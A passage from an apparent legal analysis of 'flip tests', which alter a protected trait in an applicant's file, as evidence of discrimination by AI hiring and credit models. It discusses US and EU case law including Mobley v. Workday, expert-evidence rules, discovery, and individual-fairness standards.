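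The harm needn't be significant, either. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court required only that a worker show "some harm" to the terms of her employment. Losing an interview because of a tiny deduction would probably qualify.

Title VII's ban on classifying applicants by a protected trait might not require harm. On a broad reading, an employer violates the ban as soon as it starts using a model that deducts points for race, even if the deduction hasn't yet changed anyone's result. A witness pair could then be evidence of a violation.

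### Whether anyone was harmed

Even under the broad reading, a private plaintiff must still show that the rule harmed her. *Muldrow* set a low threshold for harm but kept the requirement. The two records in a witness pair don't describe real people, so no one lost a job when the model rejected one of them.

American federal courts also require a concrete injury, whatever the statute covers. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those files by class members whose files the agency had sent to a business, but not by the 6,332 whose files it had not sent out. A model that would mistreat someone who never applies seems even further from causing an injury.

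A witness pair can still be useful as a lead. If a search shows that a hiring model penalises women with short work histories and advanced degrees, the tester can look for real applicants who fit this description and run the flip test on their files. A public agency may also be able to act without waiting for a victim.

European Union law gives such agencies more scope to sue. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company had said publicly that it wouldn't hire Moroccan installers because customers didn't want them in their homes. An equality body sued without naming anyone the company had turned down. The EU's highest court held that the statement could be direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim, because it would strongly discourage people from applying. That reasoning doesn't apply easily to an obscure flip inside a model, because the flip can't discourage people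 who don't know about it. But a European court might be less concerned than an American one about the lack of an individual claimant.

Defenders of AI systems also point out that people would probably fail the same test. Basu and Chakraborty chose their three kinds of change, to demographic details, prestige and wording, because all three are known to bias people. If a hiring manager could review millions of imaginary applicants without remembering any of them, she would surely treat at least one matching pair differently. Courts ask about the people she actually turned down, and have never held that such hypothetical inconsistency makes her unfit to hire.

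That is a good argument against treating a witness pair as a violation, but a weak defence to a real applicant's claim. The law does not permit the manager's own flips either, and she escapes liability for most of them because nobody can prove them. A model also repeats the same mistake for every employer that uses it. If one vendor handles ten million applications a year, a flip that harms one applicant in 10,000 harms 1,000 people.

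The difference between real and invented applicants therefore answers much of the worry that every model is unlawful. It doesn't help a company if real people were denied jobs or loans because of its deduction for race. That company would do better to remove the deduction than to argue that other companies make the same one.

### Removing the trait and its cues

Not every model has to fail a flip test, because a scoring model can't flip on a feature it doesn't receive. If the invented lender deletes the column for group membership, changing an applicant from group B to group A leaves the input unchanged. A deterministic model then returns the same score, so no search will find a witness pair.

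Proving by search that a model has no witness pairs is hard, though. Huang and colleagues took five networks and set every weight leading out of the age input to zero, so that age could no longer affect the decision. PyFair confirmed within half an hour that two of them had no witness pairs, but ran out of time on the other three. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash and colleagues adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that testing can show that discrimination is present but never that it is absent. An employer will find it much easier to show a court a list of the model's inputs that does not include the protected trait.

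Deleting the group column guarantees a flip rate of zero, but not much else. Suppose the lender retrains its model without the column, and the new model takes 5 points off anyone who lives in certain postcodes. If 80% of group B lives in them but only 10% of group A, applicants from group B still lose 4 points on average, while those from group A lose half a point.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a small hiring program. The program considers only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where 1 is best. It hires anyone whose college is in the top five, or whose experience minus college rank is above −5. In the invented population, belonging to one ethnic group makes the college rank 5 places worse.

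An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores 13 − 16 = −3, so the program hires him. If he had belonged to the group and attended a college ranked 21st, he would have scored −8 and the program would have rejected him. Changing only his ethnicity has no effect, because it isn't an input to the program. But when Akash and colleagues also adjusted the college rank, the decision flipped for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants. This kind of adjusted comparator fits disparate impact more naturally than disparate treatment.

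Their proposed repair has its own legal problem. They learned rules describing which applicants would flip, and blocked or changed the program's decision for those applicants, which reduced the number of flips from 2,250 to 2. However, at least one of the rules depends partly on ethnicity, so an employer that used it would be looking at the trait it had removed.

Barach's audit gives some idea of how much of a real disparity can remain when the three traits are in effect switched off. He replaced every flipped decision with the one the model made after he had changed those traits. This raised the rate at which the Adult model advanced women from 7.8% to 44.9% of the rate for men, still far below the regulators' 80% warning line. Education and working hours accounted for much of the remaining gap.

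By Barach's figures, the improvement would also have reduced the share of people advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%, which the ratio does not show. Most of the people whose decisions flipped had been advanced because of their traits, so correcting the flips meant rejecting them. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies would have to lower the cut-off to fill them, so some applicants would gain places and others would lose them.

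Removing the trait from a language model is harder because race and sex can appear anywhere in the text. One option is to have the model fill in a form with the relevant facts of each case, then apply fixed rules to the form to make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with nine models. Across changes of name, prestige and wording combined, it reduced the flip rate for seven of them, with a median reduction of 49%. In hiring, there were no flips. But GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. Even if the rules don't use the name, it can still affect how the model describes the applicant's experience in the form.

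### Discriminatory or merely arbitrary

A company may admit that its model's decisions flip when a tester changes the name, but argue that they flip when almost anything changes. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, trivial edits to punctuation or wording flipped about 5% of decisions, compared with 2.2% for demographic changes. Two models, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had no demographic flips, but each was tested on at most about 100 cases, so its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

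This kind of sensitivity is common in machine learning. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022), in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, treat it as a kind of unfairness separate from discrimination. They imagine two neighbours, Alex and Barbara, who share the same race, sex, age and religion and are arrested for the same crime on the same day. Both have recently lost their jobs, which gives each of them 2 points on a risk assessment used in Ohio. Alex moved house seven months ago, which adds no points, so she is low-risk. Barbara moved six months ago, which adds a third point and makes her medium-risk. A court might release Alex and keep Barbara in jail, but a protected trait would not be the reason.

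Bambauer and colleagues recommend finding and investigating these jumps, but they don't think developers should remove all of them. Some jumps reflect overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data, and should be removed. Others may be accurate, and smoothing them out can create a different kind of unfairness.

Private employers in the United States are generally free to hire and fire arbitrarily, as long as they don't do so for a reason the law forbids. British law is stricter about dismissals, but it also distinguishes unreasonable treatment from discrimination. In *Glasgow City Council v Zafar* (1998), the House of Lords held that an employer's unreasonable treatment of an Asian worker didn't by itself show that it would have treated a white worker better. Arbitrariness can therefore be an answer to a discrimination claim.

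Whether near-universal flips excuse a model depends on what the tester changed. Suppose a deterministic model has a column for race and is so erratic that changing any one of an applicant's race, her postcode or the month she moved house would flip the decision. The flips on postcode and month don't excuse the use of race. Under *Bostock*, an event can have several but-for causes, and race is one of them here, even if the model's response to race is as arbitrary as its response to the month.

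A name is different because it only signals race. Suppose a résumé model always gives the same answer to the same input, and rejects an applicant named Jamal. A tester tries his résumé with 40 Black-sounding names and 40 white-sounding ones, and the model accepts 20 of each. Replacing "Jamal" with any of the accepted white-sounding names flips the decision, but so does replacing it with any of the accepted Black-sounding names. Something about the name Jamal caused the rejection, perhaps the way the model splits it into pieces, but there is no sign that it was race.

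If the model instead accepts 16 of the 40 Black names (40%) and 22 of the 40 white ones (55%), the gap could reflect race, although 80 names on one résumé aren't enough to rule out chance. A model can be both erratic and biased, so a company defending its model has to show that changes of race have no consistent effect beyond the general instability. Showing that the model also reacts to punctuation isn't enough.

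To check whether flips reflect general sensitivity to wording, Basu and Chakraborty compare the change being tested in each case with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. If changing the name flips decisions more often than the random substitutions do, general sensitivity probably isn't the whole explanation. The tester should still include name changes within the same racial group, since a model may react more to any name than to an ordinary word.

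They also had another language model compare the reasons given for the two decisions in each flip. They called the 13% of demographic flips with equivalent reasons spurious and treated the other 87% as "reasoned". That label overstates the evidence of bias, because a model that had reached opposite answers by chance would probably also have written different reasons to justify them.

An applicant harmed by a purely arbitrary model may still have a remedy outside discrimination law if the decision-maker is a government. Bambauer and colleagues compare this unfairness to the constitutional rule against irrational distinctions between similar people, which applies whether or not they belong to a protected group. American courts usually apply that rule very leniently, but they scrutinize a decision more closely when it affects a fundamental right. Barbara, jailed because of a one-month difference,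 would therefore have a better chance of success than a job applicant rejected because of a misplaced comma.

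## How flip evidence reaches a court and what it must survive

Before flip evidence can help a claimant, she has to plead a case against a model she has never seen, get access to it, and find an expert who can defend the test against the company's rebuttal. *Mobley v. Workday* has been through several of these stages since 2023, so it is a good guide to where American claimants get stuck. None of its main rulings concerned a flip test, and no leading American case has decided whether a flip test on an AI system is admissible.

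### Pleading a case without seeing the model

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Among other gaps, he had not said whether the software screened people by the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture (Law and the Workplace, 2024), though an outsider could hardly have known this.

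Mobley's second complaint was more successful than his first. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let its disparate-impact claims proceed. She found it plausible that Workday's software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in Workday's training data, and the fact that the employers were in many industries and had little in common except Workday. Lin also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software.

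Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, awareness of a disparity is not enough to show intent. Mobley had adequately alleged that he was qualified and that the software could infer his race and age from his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Lin said he could ask to restore the claims if he later found evidence of intent.

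A flip might have helped Mobley if he had been able to replace Morehouse with a similar but mostly white college and had seen his score rise. The test for disparate treatment that Lin applied can be met by circumstances that "give rise to an inference of discrimination", and the higher score would arguably have been such a circumstance. However, Lin might have regarded it as another discriminatory effect and still asked what anyone at Workday had intended.

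At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that unless the vendor was liable as an agent, nobody would be. Changing the college on a few résumés would quickly reveal the screening, but proving what the vendor knew would take other evidence.

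### From one applicant to 15,000

In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join his age claim. The claim covers people who applied through Workday from September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation and told the parties to work out where to draw the line.

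A flip test may therefore do better to record the match label than the hiring decision. Suppose a tester changes a graduation date from 1995 to 2015, adjusts the work history to fit, and the label rises from "fair" to "good". Nobody can say whether the employer would have interviewed the applicant. But Lin wrote that applicants who want an injunction need only show that they had to compete on an unequal footing, whether or not they would have got the job. Damages may require more. Lin was discussing who may bring a disparate-impact claim, but her reasoning also supports the invented lender's 388 applicants, who had to meet a higher standard but didn't lose a loan because of it.

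The 2025 order was provisional and relied mostly on allegations. The plaintiffs were then slow to gather evidence, and in January 2026 Lin criticised their lawyers (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not subpoenaed any of them.

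Workday also asked the court to dismiss the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected that argument in March. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

In her ruling of 22 June 2026 on the plaintiffs' latest complaint, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. But she kept a disability claim alleging that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in work history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias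 in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

A tester could check that last claim by closing an eight-month gap in a résumé and seeing whether the match label improves. If it did, the plaintiff would still have to show that gaps are linked to disability, since people also take time off to travel or look after children.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November, Workday opposed certification and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

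### Queries, logs and old versions

A claimant with query access can submit files to a model and see the results, which is enough to run a flip test on the current version. But to test her own case, she needs to know exactly what the model received, and a lender may have added credit bureau information that she has never seen.

Logs can fill that gap. A good log records the input, the score, the date and the model version. For a language model, it also records the instructions and any random seed. It also proves that the software scored her at all. Workday says there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. However, a log covers only her real file, so she still has to run the altered one through the software.

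Ideally, the tester runs both files on the version of the model the company used on the day of the decision. If the invented lender's March model again gives the unchanged file 597 points, she has reproduced the decision.

The lender may no longer have the March version of its model. Federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve, but a judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A lender that deleted its old model during a routine update, before anyone had complained, has probably done nothing wrong. The claimant's best substitute is to test the versions from before and after the missing one. If the decision on her file flips in both, it probably would have flipped in the March version too.

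The *Mobley* plaintiffs tried to get Workday's own test results. In 2025 they asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's evaluation data, and Workday answered that "no such data exists" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, N.D. Cal. 2025). They also asked for its bias-testing data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused this request on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

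She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. The contracts give customers ownership of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so in her view Workday did not control it. The plaintiffs then subpoenaed employers, some of which told them to ask Workday for the data.

An employer could probably keep its own flip tests secret in the same way, by having its lawyers run them to give legal advice. This makes testing less risky for the employer, but a claimant may never see the results. Privilege doesn't cover how the model behaves, though, so a claimant could ask to run her own test on résumés she has written. She wouldn't need the company's bias tests or anyone's personal data. None of the disputes Beeler decided involved such a request.

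### A proposed test for access

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, FAccT 2026) describes a catch-22 in which a claimant needs evidence to justify her request for access but can't get that evidence without access. The paper reviews 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

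One proposal gives judges a three-part test. The judge first compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The claimant's request fails if she can already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge then weighs the benefit of the requested access to the claimant, *B*, against the risk to the company, *R*. The benefit is roughly what it would cost her to get the same access some other way. The risk is the company's possible loss, taking into account how likely it is. The judge compares the ratio with the one for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim:

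*B*(requested) / *R*(requested) ≥ *B*(minimum) / *R*(minimum)

For example, suppose query access to the invented lender's model is the minimum. It would save the claimant the $300,000 cost of imitating the model, but it creates a 1% chance of exposing a trade secret worth $1 million. The risk is $10,000, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 30. A full copy of the model and its training data might have a benefit of $600,000, but a 10% chance of exposing the secret makes the risk $100,000. The ratio is then 6, so the larger request fails.

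Even if the request passes, the company can propose an alternative that serves the claimant's purpose equally well without lowering the ratio. The lender might offer to run her files on its own computers while both sides' experts watch. It could even let the court presume against it instead of granting access.

Under this test, most claimants could probably run a flip test, because queries reveal little about how a model works. But the safer the minimum is for the company, the higher its ratio, and the harder it becomes to get anything more. If supervised queries carried almost no risk, nearly every larger request would fail, however useful it was. For a hiring case, Cen and colleagues suggest that the minimum might be query access, information on how the employer uses the system and possibly a sample of applications. A claimant who wants to prove why she was rejected should argue that the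 minimum also includes her log and the old version of the model.

### Rule 702 and the error rate

In federal court, expert testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that it probably rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges usually consider the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which include whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether standards control its use.

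A flip test does well on testability because the other side's expert can repeat it. The error rate is hardly an issue for a deterministic scoring model, but an expert who has tested a language model will need to report one.

In the earlier résumé example, Jamal's chance of acceptance was 0.40 and Greg's was 0.55. If each version is run once, the system accepts only Greg 33% of the time. If the name had no effect and both chances were 0.40, it would still do so 24% of the time. A judge could reasonably exclude an expert who relied on one such pair, because the result is almost as likely without discrimination as with it.

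Now suppose the expert runs each version 200 times and decides in advance to report an effect only if Greg's acceptance rate is at least 10 points higher than Jamal's. If the name makes no difference, the expert will report an effect only about 2% of the time. With the real 15-point effect, the expert will report one about 86% of the time.

She also needs the controls already described for a credible test, including reruns and name changes within a racial group.

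*Daubert* also requires "fit", meaning that the evidence must help to resolve the actual dispute. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that judges may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too large. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a published audit. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, is weak evidence about an employer that uses another model with its own instructions. Such studies are more useful at the start of a case. In the 2024 order, Lin counted the academic literature on biased algorithms in Mobley's favour when deciding that he had plausibly alleged causation.

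The fit requirement also limits what the expert may conclude. She can testify that changing the group letter raised the claimant's score from 597 to 601, but she normally can't tell the jury that the lender broke the law.

The federal judiciary's rules committee has proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Given the remaining steps, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

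Rule 707 would probably matter less for flip tests than its subject suggests. It is aimed at a party who offers a program's output as a reliable conclusion, such as an estimate of a car's speed. A claimant who shows the jury that a model rejected Jamal is offering the rejection as the conduct she is complaining about, not as proof that Jamal was unqualified. The rule would be more relevant if she used a second language model to judge why the decisions differed, or to estimate what else in her file would have been different if she had been white.

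### Lessons from housing testers

American courts have accepted a human version of the flip test for decades. A fair housing group sends a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and stories to ask a landlord about the same apartment, then compares what they are told. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she had never wanted an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about what is available. The white tester had no such claim because he was told the truth.

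The two copies of a file used in a flip test match far more closely than two human testers can. A landlord may prefer one tester's manner, or may have rented out the apartment between the two visits. Courts still regularly admit tester evidence, and in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983) a federal appeals court described it as often valuable and sometimes indispensable.

Testers usually appear as ordinary witnesses who report what they saw and heard, so Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony don't apply. A person who submitted two résumés to an employer's public website could likewise testify about what she sent and what came back. She would need an expert only to explain what the difference meant, which is the difficult part when the system is a language model.

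Testers' right to sue is less secure in employment than in housing. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed two Black women who had posed as job applicants to sue under Title VII. It rejected their section 1981 claims because they hadn't wanted a contract.

Testing a website without permission usually breaches its terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles to check job sites for discrimination and feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking statute. A federal judge held that merely violating a site's terms was not a crime under that statute, though the company that runs a site can still block the researchers' accounts.

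### What the company will say

Bot Mutiny's summary of Workday's November filings indicates which objections a flip test could face. Judge Lin has not yet ruled on any of them.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. A flip test could help with both problems. The tester chooses the dates on each résumé, so she does not need to know applicants' ages, as an expert comparing real applicants' results would. She could also give an opinion on whether those dates caused a lower match label.

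Workday also argues that the challenged features are too varied for a single case. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately. The tester could run the same résumés through each feature under several common configurations. If older applicants did worse every time, that would support a single case. If they did worse in only one feature, the class might have to shrink to the people that feature scored.

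A flip test does not help rebut the argument that recruiters make the decisions, because a tool could lower older applicants' scores while recruiters ignored those scores. There is some evidence on this point in Workday, where the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is relevant but weak, because most applications fail everywhere. BIN 1230 relays the plaintiffs' figures that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Even if the software made rejection noticeably more likely, applicants would mostly report rejection or silence from both groups of employers. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews before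 and after each employer turned the feature on.

### Easier proof in Europe

In the Finnish case described earlier, in which a bank refused a man online credit, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal based its decision on reasoning very close to a flip test. It issued the decision on 21 March 2018 and set the conditional fine at €100,000.

The proof was simple because the system awarded points for each characteristic. Anyone who knew the points could replace those for a man with those for a woman and recalculate the total, without running the software or accounting for noise. The tribunal also objected that the bank had judged him by how other people in his categories had paid their debts rather than by his own finances.

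To do the same calculation, other applicants need to know how a company reached its decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's highest court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

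This is close to a right to a flip test, but the court offered such a test only as one possible form of explanation. A company might explain how a higher income would have affected the decision and leave out age or sex. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That holding would make it harder for a vendor in Workday's position to avoid responsibility by arguing that its customers make the decisions.

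The burden of proof shifts to the defendant once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination. A consistent flip on the claimant's own file should normally be enough to create that presumption. Once the burden has shifted, if the defendant has deleted the old model or kept no logs, the resulting uncertainty counts against it.

The defendant's secrecy can count against it even earlier. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand, and the EU court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a company twice rejected a qualified engineer without an interview and told her nothing about the person it had hired. The EU court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose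 anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

Applicants whom the employer would have rejected anyway get no damages under Title VII, but they can get some under EU law. *Draehmpaehl* (1997) concerned a man who had answered an advertisement for a female assistant. The EU court allowed national law to cap compensation for such applicants at three months' salary if the employer proves they would not have got the job.

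In Britain too, the claimant needs some evidence before the burden of proof shifts. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications had been turned down for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail, most of them in IT. At the tribunal, Royal Mail called none of the managers who had turned him down. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the tribunal did not have to count this against the company, and he lost because he had not proved enough to shift the burden. If software had made those decisions, a flip on one of his own applications might have shifted it.

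## Standards of individual fairness that courts could adopt

A court that admits a flip as evidence must still decide how much it proves. Judges could choose from at least five rules, some from computer science and some from other areas of law, and these rules can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Strict invariance

Under the simplest rule, a claimant wins if changing the protected trait in her file changes the decision. The applicant with 597 points would prove her case by showing that she gets 601 when her file lists group A instead of group B. She doesn't have to show what anyone at the lender intended or how many other people lost points.

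The lender can reply that the applicant tested the wrong version of the model, that she changed something besides her group, or that a loan officer would have turned her down anyway. It is no defense that the deduction is small or makes the model more accurate.

A standard that a single flip satisfies works well for a scoring model, which always gives the same answer to the same file. It is close to useless for a language model, because noise alone can produce a flip and a claimant who doesn't get one on the first try can run the test again.

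A court could fix the rule by comparing each name's chance of acceptance instead of single answers. But two names will almost never have exactly the same chance, even if both are white-sounding, so the court would have to decide how large a difference counts.

### Similar treatment for similar people

The best-known definition of individual fairness puts a limit on that difference. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that for any two people *x* and *y*,

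*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Under this condition, the difference in how the system treats two people may not exceed the difference between them. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible decisions about *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance between the two people for the task at hand is *d*, which in the simplest version runs from 0 (alike in every way that matters) to 1.

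For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest *D* is the gap between the two applicants' chances of acceptance. Greg's 0.55 minus Jamal's 0.40 is 0.15. If a court holds that a name is irrelevant to warehouse work, the distance between the two files is 0, and the employer has broken the rule because the gap exceeds it. If two applicants instead differ by a year of experience, and the court sets that distance at 0.2, the same gap of 0.15 would be lawful. A claimant can use this rule to compare herself with a real colleague who is slightly different from her, as well as with an altered copy of her own file.

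Dwork and colleagues also offer a second *D*, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of the same outcome. The choice of *D* matters when few people succeed. Raising someone's chance from 1% to 3% is a change of only 0.02 on the first measure but about 1.1 on the second, because the chance has tripled. Greg and Jamal are only about 0.32 apart on the second measure.

The rule fits badly with cut-offs. A lender that rejects everyone with 599 points and approves everyone with 600 treats two nearly identical people as differently as it can. To comply, it would have to raise the chance of approval gradually, for example by one percentage point for each point of score between 550 and 650. Dwork and colleagues accept that such systems decide partly at random, and they show how to calculate the one that follows the rule with the smallest loss to the company. A judge is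 unlikely to order a bank to decide loans partly at random, but she could apply the rule to the score instead of the decision. The man with 580 points would then have a complaint, because a member of group A with the same record gets 584.

The harder problem is deciding who sets *d*. The lender might argue that group B defaults more often, so two applicants with identical finances are some distance apart if they belong to different groups. Accepting that argument would legalise the deduction. *Manhart* is a good reason to reject it for the group letter itself, but somebody must still decide how much distance a missed payment or a postcode creates. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledged that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging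 parts of their framework.

Later researchers have made the task smaller. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds a small tolerance to the right-hand side of the condition and suggests that a panel of experts could score a sample of pairs, though a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls learning the distance from data "notoriously hard", because without more context the question has no well-defined mathematical answer.

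Public opinion supports treating similar people similarly, which is how participants in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) overwhelmingly understood fairness. But this principle doesn't specify what makes two job seekers similar or how to measure their similarity.

### When a small difference may fairly matter a lot

Bambauer and colleagues recommend that companies investigate sharp jumps in a model's decisions. They also describe how to find the jumps and what might make one fair.

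For numerical features, an auditor divides the change in the input by the change in the output and flags any ratio below a preset threshold. The auditor must choose how to measure the change in the input. An American household whose income rises from $20,000 to $30,000 moves from the 14th percentile to the 23rd, while one whose income rises from $200,000 to $300,000, the same proportional increase, moves only from the 91st to the 96th. Bambauer and colleagues think percentiles often capture differences between people better than dollars do, although percentiles can mislead at the extremes or when people fall into separate clusters.

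A yes-or-no feature always changes by one unit, so a ratio can't separate trivial features from important ones. Bambauer and colleagues tentatively treat all such changes as small and send those with large effects to human reviewers. A recent bankruptcy can reasonably decide a loan application, but owning a Mac instead of a PC probably shouldn't, even though it helps predict repayment, because nobody has a good explanation for the link once the model accounts for the applicant's income. Buying pads to protect the floor from furniture legs is a borderline case, since it may show caution.

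Standards of individual fairness that tolerate sharp jumps in outcomes after small changes do not treat a change of sex as a small change. Disparities by sex are unfair under these standards for separate reasons, so a defendant can't use the tolerance for sharp jumps to excuse a decision that flips when a protected trait is changed. The tests based on these standards are more useful when the defendant attributes the decision to something else in the file.

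The EEOC used this kind of reasoning in its 2000 guidance on pay. In its example, Jones, who belongs to a racial minority, earns $8,000 less than Smith, the most similar white employee. The employer points to Jones's shorter service and lower performance rating. But among the white employees, a difference of one year of service, one rating point or both accounted for a pay difference of at most $3,000. The EEOC concluded that the $8,000 gap was presumptively discriminatory.

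In effect, the EEOC measured the distance between Jones and Smith by how the employer treated its white staff. A court could do the same with a model. It could add the same missed payment to the files of applicants from groups A and B and check whether those in group B lose more points. This wouldn't prove that the penalty is fair, but the lender would have little basis for objecting to a standard taken from its own scoring.

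Bambauer and colleagues argue that some sharp jumps are fair because they reflect real thresholds. Most Americans qualify for public health insurance at 65, so a poor person of 64 may be a worse credit risk than one of 65. A model can also find a true pattern before anyone understands it, and smoothing the pattern away might hide a fixable problem.

Other jumps lack that justification. In an example invented by Bambauer and colleagues, a bank's model records only whether an applicant earns at least $50,000. An applicant who earns one dollar less than that gets a credit limit of $11.50 instead of $5,011.50, although the bank could easily have used exact income. They also object that jumps like this violate the ordinary expectation of proportionality and encourage gaming, as when people buy floor pads because they have learned that doing so raises their credit score.

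They recommend that a company simulate removing each suspicious jump, then measure how the model's errors change and which groups bear them. They deliberately offer no formula for the final choice, which is sensible for a company but leaves a judge without a rule. Disparate-impact law partly supplies one. If a jump harms one group more and nobody can explain it, the company will struggle to show that the jump is a business necessity, at least under the traditional reading of that test.

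### Counterfactual fairness

A third rule would adjust the claimant's file to describe the person she would probably have been without the protected trait, then compare her with that person. To make the adjustments, she would need a causal model of how belonging to her group has affected her income, debts and other details in the file. The lender could dispute that model, or argue that lenders are allowed to consider income regardless of its cause.

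Suppose the claimants' expert estimates that belonging to group B reduces people's scores by 10 points through lower income and higher debts, on top of the 4-point deduction. Everyone with a score from 586 to 599 would then have been approved as a member of group A. At three applicants per point, that is 42 people. The lender's expert puts the indirect effect at 2 points, which leaves 18 people. Running the lender's software again can't settle this, because the experts disagree about how much belonging to group B affects people's income and debts.

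Even if the two sides agreed on a causal model, it might rest on the common assumption that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, which Alvarez and Ruggieri warn is especially hard to test.

Their method lets a court set numbers such as the size of the comparison groups, the required statistical confidence and the accepted difference between the groups' rejection rates. In their invented loan data, the bank had rejected 56% of the group of women most like one claimant but none of the corresponding adjusted men. The lower confidence limit on the difference was 36 percentage points, so she could win even if the court accepted a large difference. For another woman, the rates were 100% and 87%, and the lower limit was slightly below zero. She would lose whatever difference the court accepted, even though the bank had rejected her and would have approved her adjusted file.

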